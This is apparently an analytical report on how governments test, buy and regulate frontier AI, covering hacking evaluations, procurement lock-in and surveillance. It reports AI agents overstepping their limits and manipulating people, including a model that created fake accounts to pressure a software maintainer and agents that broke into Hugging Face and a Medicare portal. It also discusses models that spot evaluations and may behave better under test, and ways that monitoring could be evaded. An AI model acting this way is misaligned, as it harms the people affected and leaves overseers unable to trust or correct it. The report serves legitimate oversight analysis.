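| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so its true success rate on this network is very probably above 78 percent, though not necessarily 100 percent. At a true rate of 78 percent, it would have only about a 5 percent chance of succeeding twelve times out of twelve. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do on its ranges before.

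Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several limits of the test. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no passwords, so in effect they started as an attacker who already had a foothold. Nobody was defending the network, so the test didn't measure whether a model could avoid detection. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. On the other hand, the models had no internet access, and AISI thinks they can probably do more than the test showed.

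The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that AISI also had OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, so the result shows what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in the company's own tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with forbidden hacking, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 percent chance of at least one success. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI also monitors accounts. The public's safety from the model depends largely on these safeguards, which Zero Energy didn't test.

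### What the government could confirm

OpenAI had rated both Astra models "Critical" for hacking, the top level in its own risk framework. One criterion for that level is that a model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. AISI concluded that its results supported the rating. Without such a test, the British government would have had to rely on OpenAI's own assessment.

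The confirmation was useful because companies can benefit from exaggerating what their models can do, and AISI ruled that out here. But it was an easy case for an overseer, because OpenAI had already said that the models were dangerous. The result is much weaker evidence that AISI would notice if a lab wrongly called a dangerous model safe.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released the model with its own safety report on 17 November. OpenAI says it launched the model with tighter safeguards for higher-risk hacking requests and more vetting of users who wanted wider access. It may have planned those measures regardless of AISI's tests. If AISI had thought them inadequate, it could have advised OpenAI to delay the release but could not have ordered it to.

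At the median prices, model use for all 23 completed Astra runs would have cost less than $7,000, which even CAISSI could afford. The larger expense was paying skilled people for five months to build a suitable network for the models to attack. Other tests need far more computing power, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that the rising cost of computing was straining evaluators' budgets. Some evaluators also said they were getting far less time with models before release, which a bigger budget can't fix.

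### When a test got out

A well-funded tester can still make serious mistakes. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI gave the model internet access because a real attacker would have it. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software maintainer and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that nobody came to harm.

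AISI discovered the problem in July, published a report on 4 August and paused its riskiest hacking tests. It resumed most testing around the end of September, after restricting internet access, setting up live monitoring and reviewing how it designs its tests (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI, which has far more money, had a similar failure in July, when its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing.

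Britain was therefore less able to check the most dangerous models for about two months. AISI's budget helped because it allowed several teams to work on the repairs, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. A centre with an eighth of the budget would probably have found it harder to spare the people. But AISI's decision to publish the failure within weeks owed more to its independence than to its budget.

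### Models that suspect a test

Testing is also getting harder because models increasingly recognise it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in 96 percent of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43 percent, as cheema (2026) noted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The figures measure different things, because AISI's includes cases where the model only raised the possibility of a test, while Anthropic counted only conversations in which its tools linked that suspicion to a choice the model made.

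Neither figure shows how much the model's behavior changes when it suspects a test, which is cheema's main complaint about Anthropic's report. The effect could be large. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 1 percent of tasks when it suspects a test and in 10 percent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of test cases, the testers will see it break instructions in about 1.4 percent of them. If it suspects a test in only 10 percent of real tasks, it will break instructions in about 9 percent of those, more than six times the rate the testers saw.

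This problem matters much less for tests like Zero Energy. A model can't break into a network by pretending, so a success is convincing even if the model knew it was being tested. A failure is less convincing, because the model might have held back. Good behaviour in a test, which is the result a company most wants to show, is the hardest to interpret.

Testers can partly get around this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, or by examining its internal computations, but both methods may become less reliable. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 interviews with experts, AISI identified more than twenty ways current oversight could deteriorate. For example, developers could build models that reason entirely in internal states that people can't read. Seven months later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues,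 2026) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

Wide adoption could help testers find out whether a model behaves better during testing than in ordinary work. A government that runs thousands of agents can record how they behave in ordinary work, where there are fewer signs of a test, and its testers could compare those records with their own results. But someone would have to keep detailed records, share them and know what to look for. Chat logs from an office assistant would be of little use, because the worrying behaviour mostly occurs when models carry out long tasks with access to other systems.

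### Executive Order 14409

The US government has a second testing arrangement, which relies more on the NSA than on CAISSI. President Trump created it on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the White House, CISA and others.

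A company can ask the government whether a model it is developing qualifies. If the model does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The company can also work with officials to choose those partners. Every step is voluntary for the company, and the order rules out using this process to create a licence or permit for new models.

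"Up to 30 days" could mean one day, and a company can avoid the process by never asking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, also notes that the order provides no new money. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that gave dangerous help with biology or deceived its users could fall below the threshold.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and applies it, and that there are no criteria for choosing trusted partners. A company that doesn't get early access can't tell why it wasn't chosen. The NSA may also have interests of its own, because a model that is good at breaking into computers is dangerous but also useful to a spy agency.

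Governments have good reasons to keep some of this secret. Attackers would learn what works from a public hacking benchmark, and companies could train their models to do well on it. But a government can hide the questions and still let outsiders judge the method. AISI admitted the setup error in Zero Energy, so readers could give the result less weight. If the NSA's benchmark had a similar error, few people could find it, which is why the Federation wants outside assessors with security clearance.

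### What the EU can demand

The European Union has given the European Commission's AI Office the legal powers that the British and American testers lack. Under the AI Act of 2024, the office supervises companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever those companies are based. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start of its enforcement powers. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

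The AI Office can demand documents from a developer. If these don't settle whether the developer is obeying the law, or if the Office suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code. It can also tell the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict the model on the European market or withdraw it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

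| Overseer | How it gets access to a model | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Voluntary agreement | No power to insist |
| AISI | Voluntary agreement | No power to insist |
| NSA, under Executive Order 14409 | Company volunteers the model | No power to insist |
| EU AI Office | Voluntary or by legal demand | Fines and limits on sale |

A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. If it had a 10 percent chance of getting caught, the fine would deter it only from violations that gained it up to €150 million. The AI Office therefore needs people who can spot violations.

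The Act also mainly covers models that companies put on the market, so a lab that uses a new model only for its own research is largely outside it. The EU's powers over the stronger models that labs haven't released are therefore much weaker than they look, and its officials may know less about these models than British testers who have a good relationship with the lab.

### Evidence that others never saw

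Some recent oversight has depended almost entirely on what companies chose to disclose. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to internal data that few outsiders ever see. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

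This is closer to an overseer's job than Zero Energy was, because METR found that a company had played down something important. However, METR is a private research organisation, and Anthropic decided how much METR could publish. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster, which may well be true. But a government that wants to check METR's estimate needs its own access to the data, however skilled its staff are. A regulator with a legal right to the data could read it in confidence without helping Anthropic's competitors.

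In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but OpenAI didn't tell the government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Even a testing institute with excellent staff could not have investigated the breach without knowing about it.

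A legal duty to report such incidents quickly would have helped. The EU's rule might not have covered this one, because it applies to serious incidents and the direct effects were minor. Better defences would also have helped, because Australia would not have had to wait for OpenAI if the portal's operators had detected the intrusion themselves. This is a good argument for adopting AI in network security, since software that monitors a system continuously may detect an agent that people would miss.

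### Did adoption make the difference?

The AI Security Institute's strength can't be a result of office adoption of AI, because the institute came first. The government set it up in 2023, about a year before 20,000 officials started trying Copilot and more than a year before the announcement of Humphrey. The institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, while most civil servants were only beginning to use AI at work.

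In the United States, government adoption and government testing of AI have moved in opposite directions. The Pentagon gave well over a million people access to language models in less than a year, and civilian agencies can buy assistants at a discount. During the same period, CAISI lost two directors and stopped publishing. Wide adoption is therefore not enough to produce a strong public tester, and Britain's example suggests that it isn't necessary either.

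This comparison covers only two countries, which differ in many other ways. CAISI's troubles show that the US government's civilian testing centre is weak and that the public can check very little of what the government knows. The government as a whole may still understand frontier models well, because the NSA may have excellent testers whose work the public never sees.

Much of what AISI can do depends on money and staff. Zero Energy, for example, took five months to build. But these resources help only if the lab provides the model, and OpenAI provided a version without safeguards. Access was even more important for METR, which could not have used public data to find the understatement in Anthropic's report. Independence mattered most after the work was done. AISI published its own failure, but CAISI's reports have stopped, and Anthropic's redactions removed much of METR's evidence.

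AISI reports that developers and researchers now commonly use one frontier model to monitor another, because an agent can produce far more text than a person can read. A testing body that had to wait a year for new models would do this monitoring badly. This supports early adoption inside the testing body, where it is already part of the job, but doesn't show whether adoption elsewhere in government helps.

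### A fairer comparison

Giving several testing bodies the same model would be more informative than ranking countries by adoption and quality of oversight, because there are too few such bodies in the world for a ranking to prove much. Before each major release, the developer could give one version to AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office, and each would submit a sealed list of the faults it found. A year later, independent researchers would compare the lists with the problems that had since appeared in use. They would also count false alarms, so that no body could do well by listing every possible fault.

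The organisers could vary access at random, giving each body four days with some models and thirty with others, or the model's full reasoning in some cases and only its answers in others. That would separate the effect of access from the effect of staff quality. If AISI's score rose as it used its extra £120 million to hire more people, and the other bodies' scores did not rise, that would be rough evidence that more funding helps.

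The effect of adoption would be the hardest to isolate, because adoption tends to rise everywhere at once. One way to do it would be to lend each testing body some officials who had run AI agents in their own departments for a year and some equally qualified officials who had not. Supervisors would assign them to models at random and record which faults each person was first to find. Daily experience might help officials find faults that appear in ordinary work, such as an agent hiding a problem it ran into, even if it didn't help them find a way into a secure network.

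## Whether buying from AI companies leads to capture

A government that adopts frontier AI mostly has to buy it from the companies it may need to regulate. Critics fear that this leads to capture, in which a public agency comes to serve the interests of the companies it buys from or regulates. Purchases lead to capture only if they change what officials decide, for example by making regulators reluctant to restrict a product their colleagues use every day. Overpaying for software isn't capture by itself, since an agency could overpay OpenAI for years and still fine it without hesitation.

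### Four routes from purchase to capture

The most familiar route to capture starts when a company offers an agency its product for almost nothing. Staff get used to it, and the agency connects it to its records. The company then raises the price, but the agency is locked in because leaving would cost too much. Officials who can't do without a supplier have a reason to avoid any penalty that might interrupt the service. If agencies keep paying after a price rise even though an equally good rival costs less, they are probably locked in.

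Agencies can also lose the skill to judge what they buy. If contractors do all the AI work, an agency may stop hiring people who could do it, and its officials will increasingly rely on suppliers to tell them what the technology can do and which rules would work. One sign of this would be that the agency couldn't keep a system running, or explain its faults, without the contractor's help.

A conflict of interest arises when the same officials buy from a company and regulate it. An official who has promised a minister that a product will save millions won't want to find that it is unsafe. If this conflict affects officials' decisions, they will probably be more lenient towards products their government uses than towards similar products it doesn't.

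Finally, people move between government and industry. An official who hopes for a much better-paid job at an AI lab may avoid annoying it, and a recruit from a lab may share its view of the risks. Movement alone is weak evidence of capture, because testing bodies need people who have worked in labs. The evidence would be stronger if officials who later joined a company had treated it more leniently in their last years in government than colleagues who stayed.

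### OneGov after the introductory offers

In 2025 AI companies sold their products to federal agencies at nominal prices through the OneGov programme. ChatGPT cost $1 per agency, Gemini 47 cents per agency and Claude $1 per user. The ChatGPT offer ended on 30 September 2026. Agencies now pay half the list price for the tokens (fragments of text) they use, as Will (2026) reported in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. Anthropic extended its offer by a month, then also began charging for usage, at a 40 percent discount. Google has kept its price and extended its offer twice, most recently to 28 February 2027, according to Will (2026) in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*.

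The effect on an agency's bill depends on how much its staff use the tools, and there are no published figures for that. GSA estimates that OneGov saved $1.4 billion on AI tools for about 3.5 million federal employees, or $400 each, which gives a rough starting point. If $400 is the list price of one employee's use for a year, an agency with 10,000 employees that buys everything from one supplier would pay $4 million a year at list price.

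| Supplier | Annual bill under the introductory offer | Annual bill under the terms of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 | $2 million |
| Claude | $10,000 | $2.4 million |
| Gemini | $0.47 | $0.47, but only until March 2027 |

An office that mainly drafts letters would use far less, so its bill might be a tenth of this. Other agencies could pay more because of a few employees. Wilkinson quotes an analyst at the research firm Forrester who warns that a small group of heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the cost. If 500 people running agents make up half of the agency's use and then double theirs, the ChatGPT bill rises from $2 million to $3 million, even with no new users.

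OpenAI's deal runs until the end of 2028. After that, the agency could have to pay the full $4 million, plus $1.8 million for the licence fee of $15 per user per month that OpenAI has waived. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), a report on an AI news site, says the agreement includes most-favoured pricing and a review after one year. Most-favoured pricing normally stops a supplier from charging one customer more than comparable customers, so it wouldn't help if OpenAI raised its prices for everyone.

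Lock-in depends on how much it would cost the agency to leave its supplier. A higher bill doesn't prove lock-in, because software companies often offer a cheap trial first, and the tool may be worth the full price. Suppose switching to a rival requires four hours of retraining for each of the 10,000 employees, at $60 an hour, and $600,000 to reconnect the agency's records and repeat the security checks. That comes to $3 million, or $1 million a year over a three-year contract. The current supplier could therefore charge up to $1 million a year more than an equally good rival before the agency would save money by leaving.

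Four hours of retraining is a generous allowance for switching chat assistants, since staff type questions into a box whichever product they use. An agency that uses AI agents to process applications in several linked systems could need months to rebuild and retest those agents. Lock-in will therefore probably become a bigger problem as agencies move from chat assistants to automated processes.

Until March, the gap between the suppliers' prices allows an unusually good test of lock-in. An agency that pays $2 million for ChatGPT when Gemini costs 47 cents either prefers ChatGPT or finds it hard to leave. To tell which, GSA could compare agencies that already used ChatGPT heavily with similar agencies choosing their first assistant. If most newcomers chose Gemini while the established users stayed with ChatGPT, that would be strong evidence of lock-in. GSA should have much of the data, because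 its agreement requires OpenAI to report agencies' usage.

GSA's own platform, USAi, also went from free to paid. Since September 2026 agencies have paid a platform fee plus the cost of the models they use, Will (2026) reported in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*. USAi makes it easier to leave an AI company, because staff can switch models without switching platforms. Leaving USAi itself could be harder, because an agency might need the months of security approval that GSA promises to spare it, as Bracken reported.

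### Microsoft's free security upgrades

The US government has accepted a similar offer before. In 2021, after Russian hackers exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product to steal data from federal agencies, President Biden asked technology companies to help improve the government's defences. Microsoft promised $150 million in technical services. It also gave agencies the security features of its most expensive licence, the G5, free for up to a year, as ProPublica reported in 2024. The G5 normally cost nearly 60 percent more than the G3 licence that many officials had. Microsoft's consultants worked inside the agencies to install the upgrades and train staff.

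Former Microsoft salespeople told ProPublica that the company expected agencies to keep the upgrades because removing them would be so much trouble. They said every Defense Department customer that took the offer, including all the military branches, began paying for the G5 in 2022 or 2023. Salespeople also advised agencies to save money by dropping rival security products, and two competitors, Trellix and Proofpoint, said they lost federal business.

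Microsoft replied that it had acted at the administration's urgent request, that agencies were free to use other suppliers, and that customers kept the upgrades because they worked well. The Defense Department said it had tested products from several companies. ProPublica's main sources were eight former employees, one of whom now works for a competitor. The renewals fit either account, since agencies would also renew a product they liked. The dropped products are better evidence of lock-in than the renewals, because an agency that had cancelled its other security tools would have to replace them before leaving Microsoft.

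*The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) compares the OneGov AI deals to Microsoft's offer, under the heading "There's no such thing as a free lunch". In both cases, companies charged little or nothing for a limited time and helped train staff. But three rival AI companies made OneGov offers at about the same time, and an agency can use all three. Another difference is that Microsoft was adding to software that officials already used all day. Google comes closest to Microsoft's position, because its deal combines Gemini with a discount on cloud services and builds on an earlier 71 percent discount on its office software. An agency that gets its email, documents and AI from Google would find it much harder to leave than one that uses only Gemini.

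### Contractors and in-house skill

Brookings looked at federal AI uses that were in operation and for which agencies had recorded an origin, and found that contractors were involved in 72 percent of them. Agencies had developed the rest in-house. Among projects not yet in operation, the split was roughly even.

Brookings suggests two explanations. Agencies may be getting better at building AI themselves, in which case the contractors' share will fall as newer projects go into operation. Or they may be able to build a prototype but need a contractor to turn it into a working system, in which case the share will stay high. Following the current in-house pilots for two years would show which is right.

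The 72 percent figure is uncertain because most entries in the 2025 inventory don't record who developed the system. Among the roughly 1,600 entries at any stage that do, contractors had a part in about 63 percent, or around 1,000 uses. Their share of the whole inventory could therefore be anywhere from 28 percent, if agencies built all the unrecorded systems themselves, to 84 percent, if contractors had a part in all of them. A contractor may also be a consulting firm that can replace OpenAI's model with Google's, so the figure measures dependence on outside skill rather than on any particular lab.

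The government has begun to rebuild its technical staff. According to a FedScoop headline in November, its Tech Force programme had 500 people, up from 10 in May. Their terms last only two years, so the government will soon have to replace them, and many will presumably go to work for technology companies. Brookings therefore recommends investing in permanent expertise as well. Will found that the Agriculture Department couldn't spare people to check its current AI system. An agency in that position will also struggle to judge whether a rival company's system is better.

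### A product too widely used to refuse

The best evidence that using a product can soften oversight of it comes from cloud software, not AI. In early 2020 the Justice Department adopted GCC High, the Microsoft cloud package whose safety FedRAMP's reviewers later couldn't vouch for. FedRAMP began its own review that April and asked for diagrams showing where Microsoft encrypted data as it moved between servers. Reviewers found the company's answers incomplete, and the process took most of five years.

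FedRAMP let agencies use GCC High during the review, and its use spread through the government and the defence industry. According to ProPublica's 2026 investigation, the reviewers felt by late 2024 that they had little choice but to approve it, largely because agencies already depended on it. They attached a warning to buyers. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no clear standard for the diagrams. Former reviewers say that Amazon and Google routinely supplied that level of detail.

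This did not require corruption. Each year of use made approval harder to refuse, because departments would have had to replace software they relied on. A similar problem could arise with AI if a testing body found a serious fault in an assistant that a million officials used. Refusing approval would be much harder if agencies had built automated processes around that model than if officials could switch to another assistant the next day.

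GSA negotiates the OneGov deals and runs FedRAMP, so it has reasons both to promote the companies' products and to be sceptical of them. FedRAMP has about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. Former staff told ProPublica that it had become little more than a rubber stamp, while GSA says it has strengthened oversight. FedRAMP also relies on outside assessors who are hired and paid by the companies under review. A former reviewer said that two assessors of GCC High had privately admitted they couldn't get the information they needed. One of them, Kratos, stands by its official assessment.

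Melinda Rogers, the Justice Department official who authorised Microsoft's GCC High in 2020, joined the company in 2025. Microsoft says there was "absolutely no connection" between the two events, and the five-year gap makes it less likely that the job was a reward. One hire can't show whether officials favour companies that might later employ them. Researchers would need records on hundreds of officials, including which products they approved, which of those later proved faulty and where the officials went to work next.

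### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Fears of capture usually assume that the supplier has the upper hand. In 2026 the Pentagon put heavy pressure on a supplier instead.

Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the wording, and the company refused on 26 February. Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March. Three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this chronology from the appeals court's opinion.

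A good democratic argument for the Pentagon's demand is that elected governments and their commanders, not a private company, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. The department also argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, since a supplier could in principle change how a system behaved after the armed forces had come to depend on it. In Anthropic's favor, a company has some right to decide what it will help with, and "lawful" is a weak limit where the law hasn't caught up with AI. For instance, agencies can legally buy some personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect.

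The courts have split. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude was a national security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

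The argument about influence over a model could apply to almost any AI company that updates its products, so the ruling may give the Pentagon leverage over Anthropic's rivals too. The effects also reach beyond the Pentagon's own contracts. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome advised government contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic products entirely. A supplier that wants to avoid the same treatment may drop limits it believes are right.

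The Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic didn't stop it from ordering the company's removal. It had alternatives, since ChatGPT and Grok joined GenAI.mil just before the 180 days ran out. But the removal was complicated by the war with Iran, which began the day after Hegseth's deadline, while the Maven targeting system reportedly still ran on Claude. A government can also lose a tool through its own decisions, as the NSA did in June when an export order cut off its access to Mythos 5.

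The rest of the government didn't follow the Pentagon's lead. GSA signed its new OneGov deal with Anthropic a month after the appeals ruling, and the health department gave the company a contract without competing bids. The dispute doesn't rule out capture either. An administration could punish a company that refuses its terms and be lenient towards those that accept them, and then neither the government nor its suppliers would check the other.

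### The GSA's contract clause

GSA has written its own conditions for AI suppliers in a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. The clause covers chatbots, agents and office software with a significant language-model feature if they handle government data. It doesn't cover AI that contractors use only internally, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. GSA issued the clause as a policy it can use immediately and plans to follow it with a formal rule, so the terms may change.

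The data rules cover the documents officials upload and also "government usage context", meaning records that reveal how the government works or what it is doing in private. A log showing that an export-control office had asked hundreds of questions about one chip maker would probably count. Hosting and support firms can see government data only as far as the contract requires, and contractors must report a serious violation of the clause within 72 hours.

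The clause overrides any conflicting company policy or terms of service on permitted use. A supplier could still forbid surveillance, as Anthropic did, only if the ban didn't conflict with the clause. The government can suspend use of a model at any time. A contractor has seven days to tell the government about any change that substantially weakens the model's safeguards or performance, as Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. This requirement partly addresses the Pentagon's worry about suppliers altering their models.

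The neutrality rules were the most disputed. A July 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". GSA removed most of that wording from the final clause and now asks contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to have their models give accurate, objective answers. But the government can still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content".

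Companies had objected to much of the draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the draft, arguing that the agency had no authority to make such a rule and that a company offering other firms' models can't take responsibility for how those models behave. Nvidia warned that the draft would exclude open models, because someone who publishes a model for anyone to download may have no contract with the government and never see government data. An industry coalition said that contractors couldn't guarantee a model's neutrality.

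Civil liberties groups, including the EFF and the Center for Democracy & Technology, also opposed the neutrality requirements. According to *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), they were more positive about the final version but not entirely reassured. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor". The EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, feared that officials could label content "ideological" and refuse to work with a company because of it. These groups worry about the state influencing what models tell people, which is close to the opposite of capture.

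GSA narrowed the clause after companies complained, which critics of industry might see as a sign of capture. The change to the neutrality rules is poor evidence of capture, because groups with no products to sell also wanted it. The new cap on contractors' liability is better evidence because it mainly benefits suppliers, though GSA might reasonably accept it to attract more bidders. If the government ends a contract because of the contractor's failure, the contractor owes at most 25 percent of the order's value for the cost of shutting down the system.

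### How to keep suppliers at arm's length

Buying from several companies is the most direct protection against lock-in, and the Pentagon's break with Anthropic would have been harder without it. It costs more in training and security checks. It also does little to limit the industry's overall influence, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may compete for a contract and still oppose the same regulation.

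Having several suppliers helps only if an agency can move its work between them. It should own the instructions, corrections and connections that its staff build around a model, in a form that other products can use. It should also keep a set of its own tasks with known answers, so it can check within days whether a rival product does the job as well. If these measures halved the cost of leaving in the earlier example, the most a supplier could overcharge would fall from $1 million a year to $500,000.

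Open models give governments another way to avoid depending on one vendor, as do publicly built models such as Apertus for simpler work. In a July 2026 letter, more than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, defended models with published weights partly because they help users avoid lock-in. The GSA clause exempts fully open models from some requirements on foreign control, but not models with only their weights published.

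The other protections depend on in-house staff who can compare the models, understand the contract and tell a senior official when a supplier is exaggerating. A small permanent team could do this for many agencies, which is a good argument for a shared platform like USAi.

Separating buyers from regulators is sensible but easy to overrate. Moving FedRAMP out of GSA would separate it from the agency that promotes OneGov, but it might not have changed the decision on GCC High. The reviewers hadn't bought the product, and they would have known how many departments relied on it even if they had worked outside GSA. It would have helped more to limit how widely agencies can use a product before its review ends, and to reject applications that are still incomplete at a deadline. These rules would slow access to useful products.

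### Evidence of softer regulation

None of these cases involved a regulator going easy on an AI lab because the government was its customer. To find out whether that happens, researchers could list suspected violations by AI companies, have outsiders rate how serious each one was without knowing which company was suspected, and then compare the penalties. If a company's penalties became lighter after it won large government contracts, while its rivals' penalties for similar violations stayed the same, that would be strong evidence of capture.

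There are probably too few leading labs and too few penalties for this to work soon. Researchers could start with FedRAMP's hundreds of past decisions on cloud services, and check whether it approved products with more unanswered security questions when many agencies were already using them. That would help show whether GCC High is a rare exception or an ordinary case.

An experiment would give cleaner evidence. Researchers could give security reviewers the same incomplete application and tell a random half of them that 20 agencies already used the product. About 90 reviewers in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in approvals from 50 to 70 percent. FedRAMP's staff is too small for that, but agencies have security officers who make similar decisions. The researchers should also test the managers who can overrule reviewers, as FAA managers overruled their staff.

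## Whether adoption gives governments too much power over people

Governments hold far more information about people than their staff can read. Their databases contain tax returns, asylum files, tips from the public and the contents of seized phones, and agencies can buy location records and utility accounts from data brokers. Guariglia warns that AI removes the privacy people had because watching them took effort. This warning depends largely on cost, because language models read text for a tiny fraction of an official's wage.

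### The price of reading a million messages

Suppose an agency holds a million messages of about 100 words each, and 100 of them contain a real threat. An official who costs $50 an hour takes 30 seconds to read a message and record a judgement. A language model uses about 500 tokens per message, including its instructions and answer, at $1 per million tokens. The model catches 99 percent of the real threats and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless messages. An official then needs five minutes to check each flagged message properly.

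| Method | Staff hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff read everything | 8,333 | $417,000 |
| Model reads, staff check what it flags | 842 | $42,600 |
| Model reads, nobody checks | 0 | $500 |

The model flags about 10,100 messages, but only 99 of them contain a threat. Checking the flagged messages costs more than 80 times as much as running the model, so an agency short of money will be tempted to check them less carefully. The model's price hardly matters, because even at $10 per million tokens it would read all million messages for $5,000. Without the model, few agencies would have spent $417,000 to have people read them, so most would have gone unread.

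Keeping a government a generation behind the labs gives people little protection from surveillance, because a cheap model from a year or two ago can sort short messages. A stronger model helps more when an agency wants to piece together one person's life from scattered records, as in Guariglia's example of working out which mosque someone attends.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants, already uses a language model to read tips from the public. The model summarises each tip so that an analyst gets the gist before reviewing the details, according to *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in the Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory. The department classes this use as "not high-impact". But if a summary left out that the informant was the reported person's angry former landlord, the analyst could read the rest of the tip differently.

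### What police and immigration agencies use

Brookings counted 86 law-enforcement uses of AI in Homeland Security's 2025 inventory, 36 percent of the department's total. The Justice Department listed 170, or 54 percent of its total. Law-enforcement uses vary widely, and Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) mentions an underwater vehicle, a model that checks passports for anomalies, and software for sorting evidence from smartphones. Homeland Security rated 35 of its law-enforcement uses as high-impact.

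Hendrix (2026) reports in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* that at least 23 of the Department of Homeland Security's systems use facial recognition or similar techniques. Some do routine jobs, such as checking that an applicant's photo is suitable for a permit. Officers use another, Mobile Fortify, to compare people's faces and fingerprints with government records. It misidentified one woman twice during an immigration raid, although ICE has called its results "definitive". The department also uses a "Hurricane Score", which predicts whether an immigrant will miss required check-ins. The Biden administration developed the score and the Trump administration inherited it. Advocates of restraint warn that any such tool can pass to a new administration in this way.

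Surveillance can do harm even when it is accurate. Hendrix cites researchers at Georgetown University who found that fear of ICE deterred people from enrolling in health care, reporting crimes and even connecting their homes to utilities.

### Who decides that a use is high-impact

Federal agencies must take extra precautions with high-impact AI, but each agency decides which of its own uses qualify. According to Brookings, the test changed between 2024 and 2025. The Biden administration asked whether AI would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, while the Trump administration asks whether AI is "the principal basis" for it.

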